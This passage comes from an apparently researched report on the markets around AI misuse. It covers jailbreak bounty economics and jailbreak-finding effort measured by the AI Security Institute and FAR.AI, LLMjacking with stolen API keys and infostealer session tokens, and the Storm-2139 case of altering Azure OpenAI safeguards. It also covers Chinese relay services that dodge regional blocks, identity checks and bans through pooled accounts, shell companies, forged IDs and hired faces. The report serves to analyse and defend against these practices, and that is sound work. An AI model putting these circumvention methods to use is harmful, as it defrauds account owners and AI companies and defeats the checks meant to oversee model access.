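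These are maximum offers, and most entrants earn nothing. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-month challenge with a top reward of $15,000, apparently the one announced in August 2024. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and none found a universal jailbreak. One full reward would have averaged at most $5 per hour of the group's work.

In February 2025 Anthropic held a similar challenge that anyone could enter. Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in total. The entrants spent an estimated 3,700 hours, so the payment came to about $15 an hour.

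OpenAI's current programme is private, and participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company is not known to have published how many people have entered or won. Anthropic opened another programme in mid-2026 for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, but its announcement did not include reward amounts.

In October, the security company Gray Swan relaunched a contest with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. OpenAI's general bug bounty, which covers other flaws, now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. That is more than three times the company's top reward for a universal jailbreak.

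### How long experts need

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests companies' models and records how long its experts take to jailbreak them. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that this time rose from ten minutes to seven hours between models released six months apart. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a matching 40-fold increase, but only for certain kinds of malicious request. The institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

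The increase was uneven. Davies found that finding a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. Differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance, which suggests that jailbreaks become harder to find when a company works on its safeguards, not simply because its models become more capable.

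In spring 2026, the institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests to GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. This test and the earlier seven-hour one may have covered different kinds of request, so the shorter time is not evidence that safeguards had weakened.

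According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's July 2026 report on GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. It developed some within hours, but with extensive access that ordinary users don't have. The institute's newest results, in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), don't cover jailbreaking because it tested the models with cyber safeguards turned off.

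FAR.AI measured the effort of finding a universal jailbreak in dollars instead of hours. It ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four models and estimated what an attacker using the same tools would spend. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field, an easier standard than getting answers to every question in a bounty challenge.

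FAR.AI estimated that finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 would cost $58 if it had to work in every field tested, and $24 if it only had to work for cyberattacks. The estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its method would cost more than $14,000. These figures are for an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models an expert could find about ten times as many jailbreaks.

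The institute had skilled staff and special access, and it tested versions of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI was still fixing, which helps explain why it could jailbreak the model within hours when FAR.AI failed. The $14,000 figure is therefore a poor guide to what a skilled person would need to spend.

Safeguards can also make each attempt less likely to succeed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. If attempts are independent, a user would need about 23 on average instead of one or two. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which raises the average from about 2.4 attempts to about 12. Both results come from the companies' own tests. More attempts also give a company more chances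 to notice the user, so a reliable jailbreak is more valuable to somebody who wants to avoid a ban.

### Why bounties are so much larger than subscription prices

No verified underground sale of a single high-value jailbreak is publicly known. The closest examples are the two services in Lin and colleagues' study that relied on jailbreak prompts. Private sales would leave little trace, so some may have happened. But in a busy market, researchers would probably have found advertisements with prices, as they have for chatbot subscriptions.

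Most of those subscriptions cost between $8 and $100 a month in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's $50,000 reward would pay for a $50-a-month subscription for more than 80 years.

A subscriber pays for a month's use of a chatbot, usually for something like phishing emails or simple malware, while OpenAI pays for the jailbreak itself. It pays only if the finder keeps the jailbreak secret and the jailbreak gets past protections on some of the most dangerous information a model can provide. The finder also risks earning nothing. In a hypothetical example, someone who spends 100 hours on a 2% chance of winning $50,000 would earn $1,000 on average, or $10 an hour.

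Companies may also lose more from a jailbreak than a criminal could gain. After the US government learned of the Amazon researchers' findings, it restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality immediately, so it suspended the model for everyone for nearly three weeks. Yet Anthropic tested the technique and found that several weaker models could do the same work without the jailbreak. If that is right, a criminal had almost no reason to buy it, but Anthropic would have had good reason to pay a great deal to learn of it first.

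Secrecy matters to Anthropic for the same reason. Its draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks gives the highest score for ease of discovery to jailbreaks that are already public, and zero to one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential.

Bounties probably do little to draw criminals away from selling jailbreaks. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, so somebody who sells malware is unlikely to apply. The biggest rewards are also for a subject most sellers don't deal in. 0DIN accepts a wider range of jailbreaks but pays according to severity, so one that only produces phishing emails would presumably earn little. Whoever found it may make more by using it in a subscription service, or may just post it for others to admire.

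Sellers don't need to jailbreak the best-protected model either. The investigations in the previous section found that two criminal chatbots ran on Grok and a third probably ran on a Google model. FAR.AI found that Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were the two cheapest models to jailbreak. Three products are too few to establish a pattern, and their sellers may have chosen those models for other reasons, such as price. But if sellers do look for the weakest safeguards, a company that improves its own may push sellers to a competitor without making criminal chatbots more expensive.

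## Stolen keys and hijacked AI accounts

Many sellers of cheap AI access use stolen keys or logins, and the AI company charges the victim. The largest known bills reached about $1 million.

### How the bill grows unseen

AI companies usually charge for API use by the token, a small piece of text that goes into or comes out of the model. Many set no upper limit, because reaching one could interrupt a customer's work, and they send the bill at the end of a billing period. Unit 42 notes that a victim may therefore notice the theft only after the thief has used an enormous number of tokens. The loss depends on how fast the thief spends and how soon somebody notices:

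loss = charges per day × days until somebody stops the use

Some victims in 2026 lost over $100,000 in a day. At that rate, a company that notices the theft within an hour loses about $4,200, while one that doesn't notice until the monthly bill arrives could lose $3 million. No known victim has lost that much, so usually somebody notices sooner or some other limit slows the thief down.

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told the Financial Times that companies new to AI may think a sudden rise in use is normal (IT之家, *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%*, 2026). Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that in several cases thieves broke into a company's cloud account and switched on AI services the company had never used.

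Unit 42 says victims have very little chance of recovering the money. AI companies have mixed incentives, because they earn revenue from the theft if the victim pays but have provided the computing for nothing if they cancel the bill. Okta, which sells login security, reports in its analysis *Signing in without actually signing in* that some companies log affected users out and delete their stored payment cards.

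### Thieves, checkers, resellers and users

The trade involves four groups. Thieves collect keys and logins, for example by using infostealer malware, phishing, or finding keys that programmers accidentally published with their code. Checkers test which ones still work. Resellers combine the working keys into a service and sell access to end users.

One person can fill several of these roles, and software does much of the checking. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes sellers who advertise stolen sessions together with programs that test them. But Google has begun to see some people specialise in breaking in and others in selling the access, according to *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026). This helps thieves, who then don't need to find customers or run a reliable service. Some relay services buy stolen keys, while others use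 accounts with free trial credits.

Resellers often spread their customers' requests over several accounts so that the service continues if the AI company disables one, and the customer may never notice the ban. Red Canary's *Cloud service hijacking* describes this arrangement.

Many end users are programmers looking for a discount, but some are criminals. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, describes an automated hacking tool that runs on stolen keys supplied by its buyers, so the keys' owners pay for attacks on other people's systems. Buyers can set a spending limit, which presumably helps keep the owners from noticing. The seller claims 1,072 findings from scans of 199 computers, but Bitsight, the security company that studied the forum, could not verify this.

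### From a possible loss to actual bills

The security company Sysdig first described this kind of theft in May 2024 and named it LLMjacking. It estimated that a victim could lose $46,000 a day, though no victim had reported such a bill.

Within months, attackers were making money from stolen access. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026), a history by a Sysdig strategist, describes how they set up shared gateways that gave customers access to several stolen accounts without revealing the login details. They added the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 within days of its release. At first they used the models a victim had enabled, but later they tried to enable others. By early 2026, researchers had found an operation that searched the internet for unprotected AI systems, tested them and resold access on Telegram and Discord. It accepted PayPal as well as cryptocurrency, so PayPal could have disrupted part of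 the business.

The losses reported in 2026 come from actual incidents:

| Victim | Reported loss | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A software architect | $25,000 | Kirk |
| A company whose cloud account had a badly configured key | Over $100,000 | Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* |
| An AI testing organisation | $600,000 in credits | Okta |
| An organisation that had accidentally exposed its login details | Nearly $1 million | Unit 42 |
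| A company whose account supplied a $60 subscription service | Almost $1 million | Sugue |

Okta also mentions a loss of nearly $1 million. None of the three companies names the victim, so Okta, Unit 42 and Google may be describing the same case. Security companies are also more likely to investigate and publicise large losses, so these figures are a poor guide to the typical victim's bill.

Hultquist says the thefts increased markedly in 2026, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes victims with fraudulent charges of hundreds of thousands of dollars. There appears to be no published count of victims that would show how fast the trade has grown. Losses may also have risen partly because thieves are using newer, more expensive models.

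### A $60 subscription on a victim's account

The subscription service in the table offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that Google believes the service runs on stolen keys. Google and Mandiant, its incident-response business, found that the service had shifted almost $1 million in costs to one company.

Antipov reports that in this case an attacker sent more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or about 17 per second. If those requests produced the whole bill, they cost about $2 each, which is high but possible for requests that include a lot of text. The published accounts don't make clear whether the attacker sent other requests.

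A seller who paid full price would have needed about 16,700 monthly subscriptions to cover a bill of $1 million. A seller using a stolen key can profit from far fewer customers. But heavy users make the victim more likely to notice and cancel the key, and the seller then has to find another.

Google expects criminals to prefer this business to cryptojacking, in which they use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Some criminals also break into companies' servers to run their own AI models, which gives them free computing without a stolen key.

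### Logins from 5,871 infected computers

Infostealer operators sell "logs", which contain passwords, keys and other login data from infected computers. They give some away to attract subscribers. Okta analysed one free batch, released on Telegram on 2 August 2026, with data from 5,871 machines in 162 countries. One victim had downloaded a tampered copy of a computer game.

The logs contained many session tokens, strings that keep a user logged in to a website. (They are unrelated to the tokens AI companies bill for.) Someone who copies a valid one can often enter the account without a password or a second login step.

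| Company | Machines with a session token | Session tokens found | Share not yet expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4,144 | 9,829 | 94% |
| Microsoft | 1,753 | 2,491 | 71% |
| Anthropic | 404 | 561 | 29% |
| Amazon | 245 | 349 | 73% |
| Cursor, a coding tool | 26 | 32 | 50% |
| Poe, a chatbot platform | 26 | 28 | 89% |

Okta's claim that most of the machines held AI-related session tokens depends on counting every Google login, which also opens a person's email. Anthropic's tokens, a better sign of AI use, appeared on 7% of machines. OpenAI uses a different type of token. Okta found 2,937 of these, most of them OpenAI's, but did not report how many machines they came from.

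There were also 24 working API keys for four services, including OpenAI and Google's Gemini, or about one key for every 245 machines. Keys are rarer than session tokens but probably more useful to a reseller, because software can use them directly. Some newer infostealers search specifically for OpenAI and Anthropic keys and for the settings files of AI tools.

Okta's counts could overstate or understate what thieves can use. Okta judged session tokens by their expiry dates, so some may already have stopped working for other reasons, such as the owner logging out. But a seller who gives logs away may first remove the most valuable ones. The batch was also small, and infostealers collect new data every day.

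### What discounts and guarantees reveal

Google's analysts found sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost up to $200 a month, so a 97% discount would reduce the top price to $6. Kirk found discounts of 70–90%, which would reduce it to $20–60. These are advertised prices, and a very low one may be bait from a seller who delivers nothing.

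Some sellers back these accounts with a replacement guarantee against bans. Such a promise would be worthless as advertising if bans were very rare, and ruinous to keep if they were constant. If accounts fail at a steady rate, the average number a seller must supply per sale is:

accounts per sale = 1 + length of guarantee ÷ average life of an account

Suppose a seller charges $6 for an account with a 30-day guarantee. If each stolen login costs $1, accounts must last at least six days on average for the seller to break even. If a login costs 10 cents, about half a day is enough. When logins are cheaper, we can infer less from a guarantee about how often AI companies ban hijacked accounts. Accounts can also fail because the owner changes the password or cancels the subscription.

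After a ban, the seller has to buy another stolen login, and that account's owner may be billed for its use. The ban therefore protects one account owner but can shift the loss to another. It hurts the seller only if replacements are hard to get.

Guarantees can also be much shorter than the subscriptions. eSentire's *Hackers are celebrating holidays big this year* describes a seller renting out ChatGPT Plus accounts that the customer would share with the original owner. The price was $6.99 for a month or $34.99 for a year, but the guarantee covered only the first month. A yearly plan cost about as much as five monthly ones. If more than about 18% of the remaining accounts failed each month after the first, yearly customers would average less than five months' use and would do better to pay monthly. A longer guarantee would have made the seller pay for those failures.

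### Microsoft against Storm-2139

Microsoft went to court over stolen access to its Azure OpenAI Service, which provides OpenAI's models to business customers. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, published in February 2025, the company accused a group it calls Storm-2139 of collecting customers' login details from public sources. The group allegedly used them to enter accounts, altered the AI services to get around their safeguards, and resold the access. It also gave buyers detailed instructions for making forbidden content, including fake intimate images of celebrities.

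Microsoft divides the network into three roles. Creators wrote the tools, providers adapted and supplied them, often at several prices, and users made the images. Microsoft's diagram shows users in countries including Russia, India and Argentina.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia in December 2024. A court order let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. When the filings became public in January, members of the group speculated about who the defendants were, and some posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers.

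Suspected members also emailed the lawyers to blame one another. One email claimed that a service running on stolen Azure keys had more than 3,500 users and that the people behind it might have stolen millions. The sender was trying to incriminate others, so the email is weak evidence of the group's size.

The lawsuit helped Microsoft identify some of the people involved. In February 2025 the company named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to police in the US and abroad. No arrest, criminal charge or final judgment is publicly known, so the allegations remain unproven.

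Microsoft says that the seizure disrupted the group's operations and that the members' reactions show a powerful deterrent effect. The reactions suggest that some members were frightened, but they don't show that anyone quit. After the Storm-1152 seizures, Microsoft reported how many fewer accounts the group was making. It gave no such figure for Storm-2139, although it could presumably have counted requests made with stolen keys before and after the seizure. It also did not report whether the users went to other sellers.

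The wider trade kept growing over the next two years, but Microsoft's lawsuit had targeted only one group, so this growth doesn't mean the lawsuit failed. Microsoft describes such disruption as continuous work that forces criminals to rebuild at greater cost.

### Caps, short-lived keys and other defences

**Spending caps**, which OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies let customers set, limit the loss even when nobody notices the theft. The caps also make each stolen key less useful to a reseller. If every key had a $1,000 cap, a reseller would need about 1,000 keys to use $1 million worth of AI. At the rate in Okta's sample, thieves would have to infect about 245,000 computers to find that many, though they can also get keys in other ways.

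But Unit 42 warns that a thief with a privileged account can remove the limits and switch off the alerts. A cap can also stop the customer's own software when the thief uses up the allowance. An AI company could reduce the first problem by requiring a second person to approve a higher limit. It could also make a modest cap the default, which would protect customers who never think about key theft but would interrupt some legitimate work.

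**Short-lived keys** give a thief less time to use or sell what they stole. Okta's data offers some indirect support, since 71% of the Anthropic session tokens had expired by the time the logs appeared on Telegram, compared with 6% of Google's. Short lifetimes help less against a thief who acts quickly. Unit 42 has seen attackers add exposed login details to a resale service within minutes, and at $100,000 a day a one-hour key could cost its owner about $4,200. Some systems store a longer-lived token that generates the short-lived ones, and malware can steal that too.

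**Scanning for leaked keys** works best before a programmer publishes the code, since thieves may find a published key almost immediately. It won't detect a key that infostealer malware has copied from a private computer. A company can search logs of stolen data for its logins and cancel them, but other people may have had them for months by then.

**Session checks** look for a login that suddenly appears on a different device or network. Thieves can hide a change of location with proxies. Accepting a key only from approved internet addresses is stricter but less practical for people who work from many places.

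A newer method ties a session token to one device, so a copy won't work elsewhere. Chrome has supported this on Windows since March 2026, but each website must also add support. Okta, which sells session monitoring, expects it to have a measurable effect in time. There is reason for caution, because Google began encrypting sensitive browser data in 2024 and infostealer developers quickly found ways around it.

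No known study has measured how much any of these defences reduces stolen-key resale. Changes in how attackers break into Google's cloud give a rough idea of what might happen if several defences worked. In Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026), the share of break-ins through weak or missing login details fell from 47.1% in the first half of 2025 to 27.2% in the second, while the share through flaws in other companies' software rose from 2.9% to 44.5%. Google suggests that better login protection may have pushed attackers towards software flaws. That shift would be an example of method displacement.

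These are shares of break-ins, though, so they don't show whether login-based attacks became less common. If total break-ins had risen by 73%, the same number of login-based attacks would have made up the smaller share. Attackers had also just learned of a serious flaw in widely used web software. The figures cover all cloud break-ins and don't count AI theft separately. But Google has seen thieves who want AI access use a similar method, exploiting flaws in the software that companies use to route requests to AI models.

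### Cheaper attacks

Stolen access can also harm people other than the key's owner. Hultquist points out that attackers get their AI cheaply while defenders pay full price. Kirk says attacks that run on a stranger's account are harder to trace.

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) gives advice on defending against them. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributes the lower cost of these attacks largely to the wide availability of automated hacking tools "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

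The NCSC did not estimate how many attackers use resellers, and some illegal resellers may not use stolen keys. Its warning also suggests a limit to what better key security could achieve, because an attacker who loses resold access can switch to an open-weight model. The agency says recent attacks have exploited familiar weaknesses, for which an open-weight model may be good enough.

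## Relay services that resell Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't offer their leading models in mainland China, but people there can buy access on shopping sites and pay in yuan. The sellers use relay services, which forward customers' requests through accounts abroad. Some relays run on stolen API keys. Others use free credits, shared subscriptions or accounts in other people's names, which often leaves the AI company bearing much of the cost.

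### Who is excluded and who buys

OpenAI also excludes Russia and Iran, according to *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic keeps Claude out of China for national security reasons, according to *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026), a Korean column about the trade. Chinese law requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment, so relays are illegal there too, but small ones are rarely punished.

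The fullest account of the relay market is Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, published in May 2026. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, found that the customers included professors, students, hobbyists, programmers and companies. Many want help with ordinary code. Apart from buying through an unauthorised reseller, they may be breaking only the rule on location, since a programmer doing the same work in Singapore could buy Claude directly. However, nobody has surveyed the customers, and Qian relied partly on informal conversations.

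Scientific papers provide firmer evidence of ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA security research centre in Germany, looked at 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 conferences. Of the 92 projects that used a language model through an API, 21 (23%) used a relay. They then searched other public code for the same relays and identified 17 services and 187 papers that used them. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of these papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China where access is restricted. They had left the relay's address in public code, so they were evidently not trying very hard to hide it.

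The number of sellers is much less certain. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quotes an occupant of a Beijing office building who said six of its roughly 30 tenants were selling access to Claude. Estimates for all of China range from thousands to tens of thousands of sellers.

### The supply chain

Qian describes a chain of separate businesses, most of which never deal with one another directly.

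| Participant | What they supply |
|---|---|
| Account merchants | Accounts that they register in bulk or acquire from other people |
| Code sellers | Foreign phone numbers for sign-up checks |
| Card suppliers | Payment cards that work for overseas billing |
| Identity suppliers | Forged documents, or real people who will pass a check |
| Relay operators | A server, a payment page and a stock of working accounts |
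| Retailers | Access bought wholesale and resold to individuals, for example on the shopping site Taobao |

*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026), a survey published by the small security company Vectoral, describes another layer between the merchants and the relays. Operators in this layer combine dozens or hundreds of accounts into a pool and replace any that an AI company bans. Lenhard found that many relay operators also run a pool, while Qian found that almost nobody runs the whole chain.

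Starting a relay service takes little technical skill. Of the 17 services in the CISPA study, 11 used free software that legitimate companies also use to share AI accounts among their staff. Unlike a legitimate reseller, a relay sells access through its own accounts, doesn't disclose where the answers come from and ignores regional restrictions. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services.

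Some businesses specialise in replacing banned accounts within 24 hours. Closing a relay leaves its suppliers and customers in place, so Qian expects a new operator to take over quickly.

### How access can cost a tenth of the official price

Relays usually charge about one yuan, or 14 cents, for use that would cost $1 from Anthropic. Qian puts the usual discount at 70–90%. Lenhard tracked 49 relays in June 2026, and the ten cheapest advertised median discounts of 94–98%. One package offered $3,333 worth of Claude for 425 yuan, about $60. (Lenhard's article describes this as 13 cents of use per dollar spent, but it is actually 0.13 yuan per dollar of use.)

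Free credits explain some of these prices. Anthropic gives new API customers $5 in credit, which a relay charging 10% of the official price can resell for 50 cents. The relay therefore profits only if an account costs less than 50 cents to create. That seems possible, since codes for several large platforms cost about 10 cents, but no price for an Anthropic code has been published.

Larger credits are more attractive to relay operators. Kirk, of Okta, describes a relay that collected $100 bonus credits from Amazon's cloud business and used them to sell Claude. A configuration error revealed that the relay had nearly 900 active users. If each used $100 worth of Claude a month, the operator would need about 30 new credits every day.

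Another seller claims to use credits meant for start-ups, which can reach $100,000 from Anthropic and $350,000 from Google. One successful application for $100,000 would equal 20,000 of the $5 credits. Companies can afford to check such large applications by hand, but checking every $5 credit that way would be impractical.

Okta also saw more than 105,000 attempts in one month to register for free trials at an AI video company. They came from 251 internet addresses, or about 420 attempts per address. Kirk recommends passkeys, which are login credentials stored on a device, because Okta has not yet seen them used in sign-up fraud. But that may be because fraudsters have not needed them.

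Another method is to share a flat-rate plan. Claude's $200-a-month Max plan allows far more use than $200 would buy through the API, because most subscribers don't use their full allowance. A relay can divide one plan among dozens of customers so that little of it goes unused. Sellers also buy other people's unused allowances and exploit discounts for companies and universities.

Some accounts come from people who pay with stolen cards, which costs the relay almost nothing. Lenhard adds that other operators pay normally, use the service, and then dispute the charge. Qian could not determine how much of the supply depends on such fraud.

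A relay can also save money by giving customers less than they ordered. It can answer a request for Claude's most expensive model with a cheaper Claude model or a Chinese one. It may also use more tokens than necessary. AI companies charge much less for text that a model has recently processed, but this discount can disappear when a relay switches accounts. A customer who gets 86% off each token but uses twice as many as necessary effectively gets 72% off. Customers can't tell whether the waste is accidental.

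### What the CISPA audit found

Zhang and colleagues tested three of the 17 relays in depth. They chose popular services that all offered the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which gave them 24 combinations of service and model. To fingerprint each combination, they asked a set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models.

Eleven of the 24 (45.83%) failed the identity test. Another three gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's, and the remaining ten had no clear problem. Some of the failures matched a specific other model, which is good evidence of substitution but not proof.

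The relays also performed badly on a medical exam. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of the questions correctly through Google's own API, but the three relays claiming to offer it each answered only about 37% correctly. The low scores don't show which model gave the answers. The relays may have scored alike because they shared a supplier or had the same technical fault.

A relay that charges 10% of the official price and has 37% accuracy still costs less than a quarter as much per correct answer as the official service. But the saving is less useful if customers can't tell which answers are correct, so the discount is more useful to a programmer, who can run the code to see whether it works, than to somebody asking about symptoms.

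Relays can also distort safety research. In some tests, answers from models reached through a relay scored nearly twice as harmful as answers from the official version, while in other tests they scored less harmful. A researcher who used a relay to test a model's safeguards may therefore have published results about a different model.

The percentages apply only to the three services at the time the researchers tested them, and a relay that passed could switch models the next day. The audit did not include Claude, so it doesn't show how often relays substitute other models for it.

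Customers can now use independent websites that test relays for substitution. A reader of ChinaTalk, which published Qian's article, commented that relays with genuine Claude charge more and that some developers seek them out. If that is right, buyers can judge a relay's quality to some extent, which would help honest sellers survive. But four of the 17 services had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished their paper. The reasons are unknown.

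### Customers' conversations as a product

Every request and answer passes through the relay's server, where the operator can keep a copy. Conversations about programming are valuable because they contain real problems and often show which solution worked. Another AI company could use them for distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Several Chinese developers told Qian that relays resell access mainly to attract customers and that their real profit comes from these logs. In May, Qian could not verify that relays were systematically selling the logs.

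In September, Anthropic reported that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought conversations with Claude from a data supplier, which had obtained them from people using a relay (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026, as summarized by 안). Anthropic has an interest in the accusation, and a single buyer doesn't show that most relays sell logs. Whether such sales pay for the discounts is still unproven.

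### Copying models through fraudulent accounts

Chinese AI companies can also collect answers themselves. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI and Google have described similar attempts to copy their models, according to Just Security.

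Requests from ordinary relay customers can make this copying harder to detect. TechInformed reports that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic said that whenever it banned an account, another immediately replaced it.

In its September report, Anthropic named seven companies. It accused Alibaba alone of 151 million exchanges between May and July, more than nine times the February total for three companies. It is unclear how much the copying grew, because better detection may explain some of the increase and the two figures may cover periods of different lengths.

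Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding their customers' questions to Claude. Moonshot allegedly sent more than 23 million exchanges this way between May and July. If so, some people who chose its Kimi chatbot received answers written by Claude. Real questions are more varied than invented ones, which makes them better training material and makes the copying harder to detect.

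MiniMax allegedly ran a relay through a company that hid its connection to MiniMax. Anthropic says this relay sold only American models, according to 안, who discloses that he is helping MiniMax enter the Korean market.

China's commerce ministry says the US government's accusations of large-scale copying have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

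### Each new check and the response to it

The table lists the main restrictions on Claude in order. No source has tracked relay prices or sales both before and after a restriction.

| Date | Restriction | Reported response | Price or volume afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2025 | Regional blocks | VPNs and relays with servers abroad | Unknown |
| By 2025 | Checks on phone numbers, cards and billing addresses | Purchased codes, cards and accounts | Unknown |
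| September 2025 | Ban on companies that are mostly Chinese-owned | Shell companies | Unknown |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's report on a network of over 20,000 accounts | New accounts in place of banned ones | Anthropic reported much more copying between May and July |
| April 2026 | Photo ID and a live selfie for some users | Forged documents and hired people | Discounts of 70–90% in May and up to 98% in June |
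| June 2026 | US order that led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide | None reported | Use of the two models stopped for nearly three weeks |

Regional blocks are easy to get around with a foreign server. Qian reports using Claude from mainland China through a connection in Singapore, without being asked for ID. Singapore had the highest use of Claude per person in the world in April 2026, and Qian presents this as a sign of hidden Chinese use. But Singapore also has many technology companies, so the ranking alone doesn't show how much of the use was Chinese.

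Phone and card checks created demand for the code and card sellers' services. Some resellers already had the email addresses they needed to register Claude accounts, in large collections left over from earlier cryptocurrency businesses, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026).

**The ownership rule** bars any company that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or another excluded region, wherever the company operates. It was meant to stop Chinese companies from buying access through foreign subsidiaries. IANS reported that by October 2026, resellers were setting up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign contracts with Anthropic or Amazon. IANS attributes this to tighter controls in general, so the ownership rule may not have been the main cause.

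A shell company takes more effort to create than a free account, and losing one should hurt a reseller more. It may also get the reseller much higher usage limits. To detect one, Anthropic would need to find out who really owns a customer, which is harder than checking where the customer is registered.

Anthropic's February report doesn't seem to have discouraged copying for long. According to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), the company later told US lawmakers that people linked to Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That campaign began about two months after the report and continued after the new identity checks.

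Identity checks apply only to some users, for example when Anthropic's systems flag suspicious activity. Sellers can try forged documents and AI-generated faces, or pay real people to take the check. Qian writes that agents recruit people in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America. The published evidence doesn't show how many Claude accounts have been verified this way.

The closest known price comes from Worldcoin, a project that scans people's eyes to prove that they are human. Sellers there offered scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30. If a verified Claude identity costs about the same, it would make farming $5 credits pointless, but it would matter much less to a relay that shares $200 plans. The number of days a shared account must last for the relay to break even is:

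break-even life = 30 × (price of plan + cost of identity) ÷ revenue from a full month

In an invented example, a relay gets $2,000 worth of use from a plan each month and sells it at 15% of the official price, bringing in $300. The account must last 20 days for the relay to break even without an identity check, or 23 days if the relay has to buy a $30 identity. If Anthropic banned such accounts after two weeks, the relay would lose money either way. Because the check adds little to the relay's costs, it would help mainly by making it easier to recognise or ban accounts sooner.

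People who lend their faces take a bigger risk than the relay does. Qian warns that criminals can reuse the images to open bank accounts or commit fraud, leaving the person pictured to deal with the legal consequences. Someone who accepts a small payment for a selfie may not know this.

The June suspension that followed the US order against foreign access covered both Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The suspension was the only restriction that clearly stopped relay access to the models it covered. Uren expected relays to begin selling Fable once it returned.

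US security agencies issued a warning in September that named six Chinese companies. About two weeks later, China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to 안's account of a report by The Information. Anthropic had said that the companies forwarded customers' questions to Claude, and in doing so sent it Chinese police data and footage from surveillance cameras. 안 suggests that China had tolerated the copying but objected to sensitive data leaving the country. The regulator had not announced any punishment by early October.

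In November, the US Commerce Department introduced a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers in other countries, according to its export-control bureau (BIS, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention resold access to models. OpenAI's new requirement that intermediaries get its approval is more relevant, but it has applied only since 20 November, so it is too early to expect much evidence of its effect.

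### Why advertised prices may hide the effect of enforcement

Relay access is still sold at a discount, so the checks have not made it expensive, but they may still have had an effect. An operator who loses many accounts can keep the same price and send more requests to a cheaper model. Customers would then pay more for each answer from the model they chose, just as buyers paid more for each working Twitter account after the 2013 purge even though list prices hardly moved.

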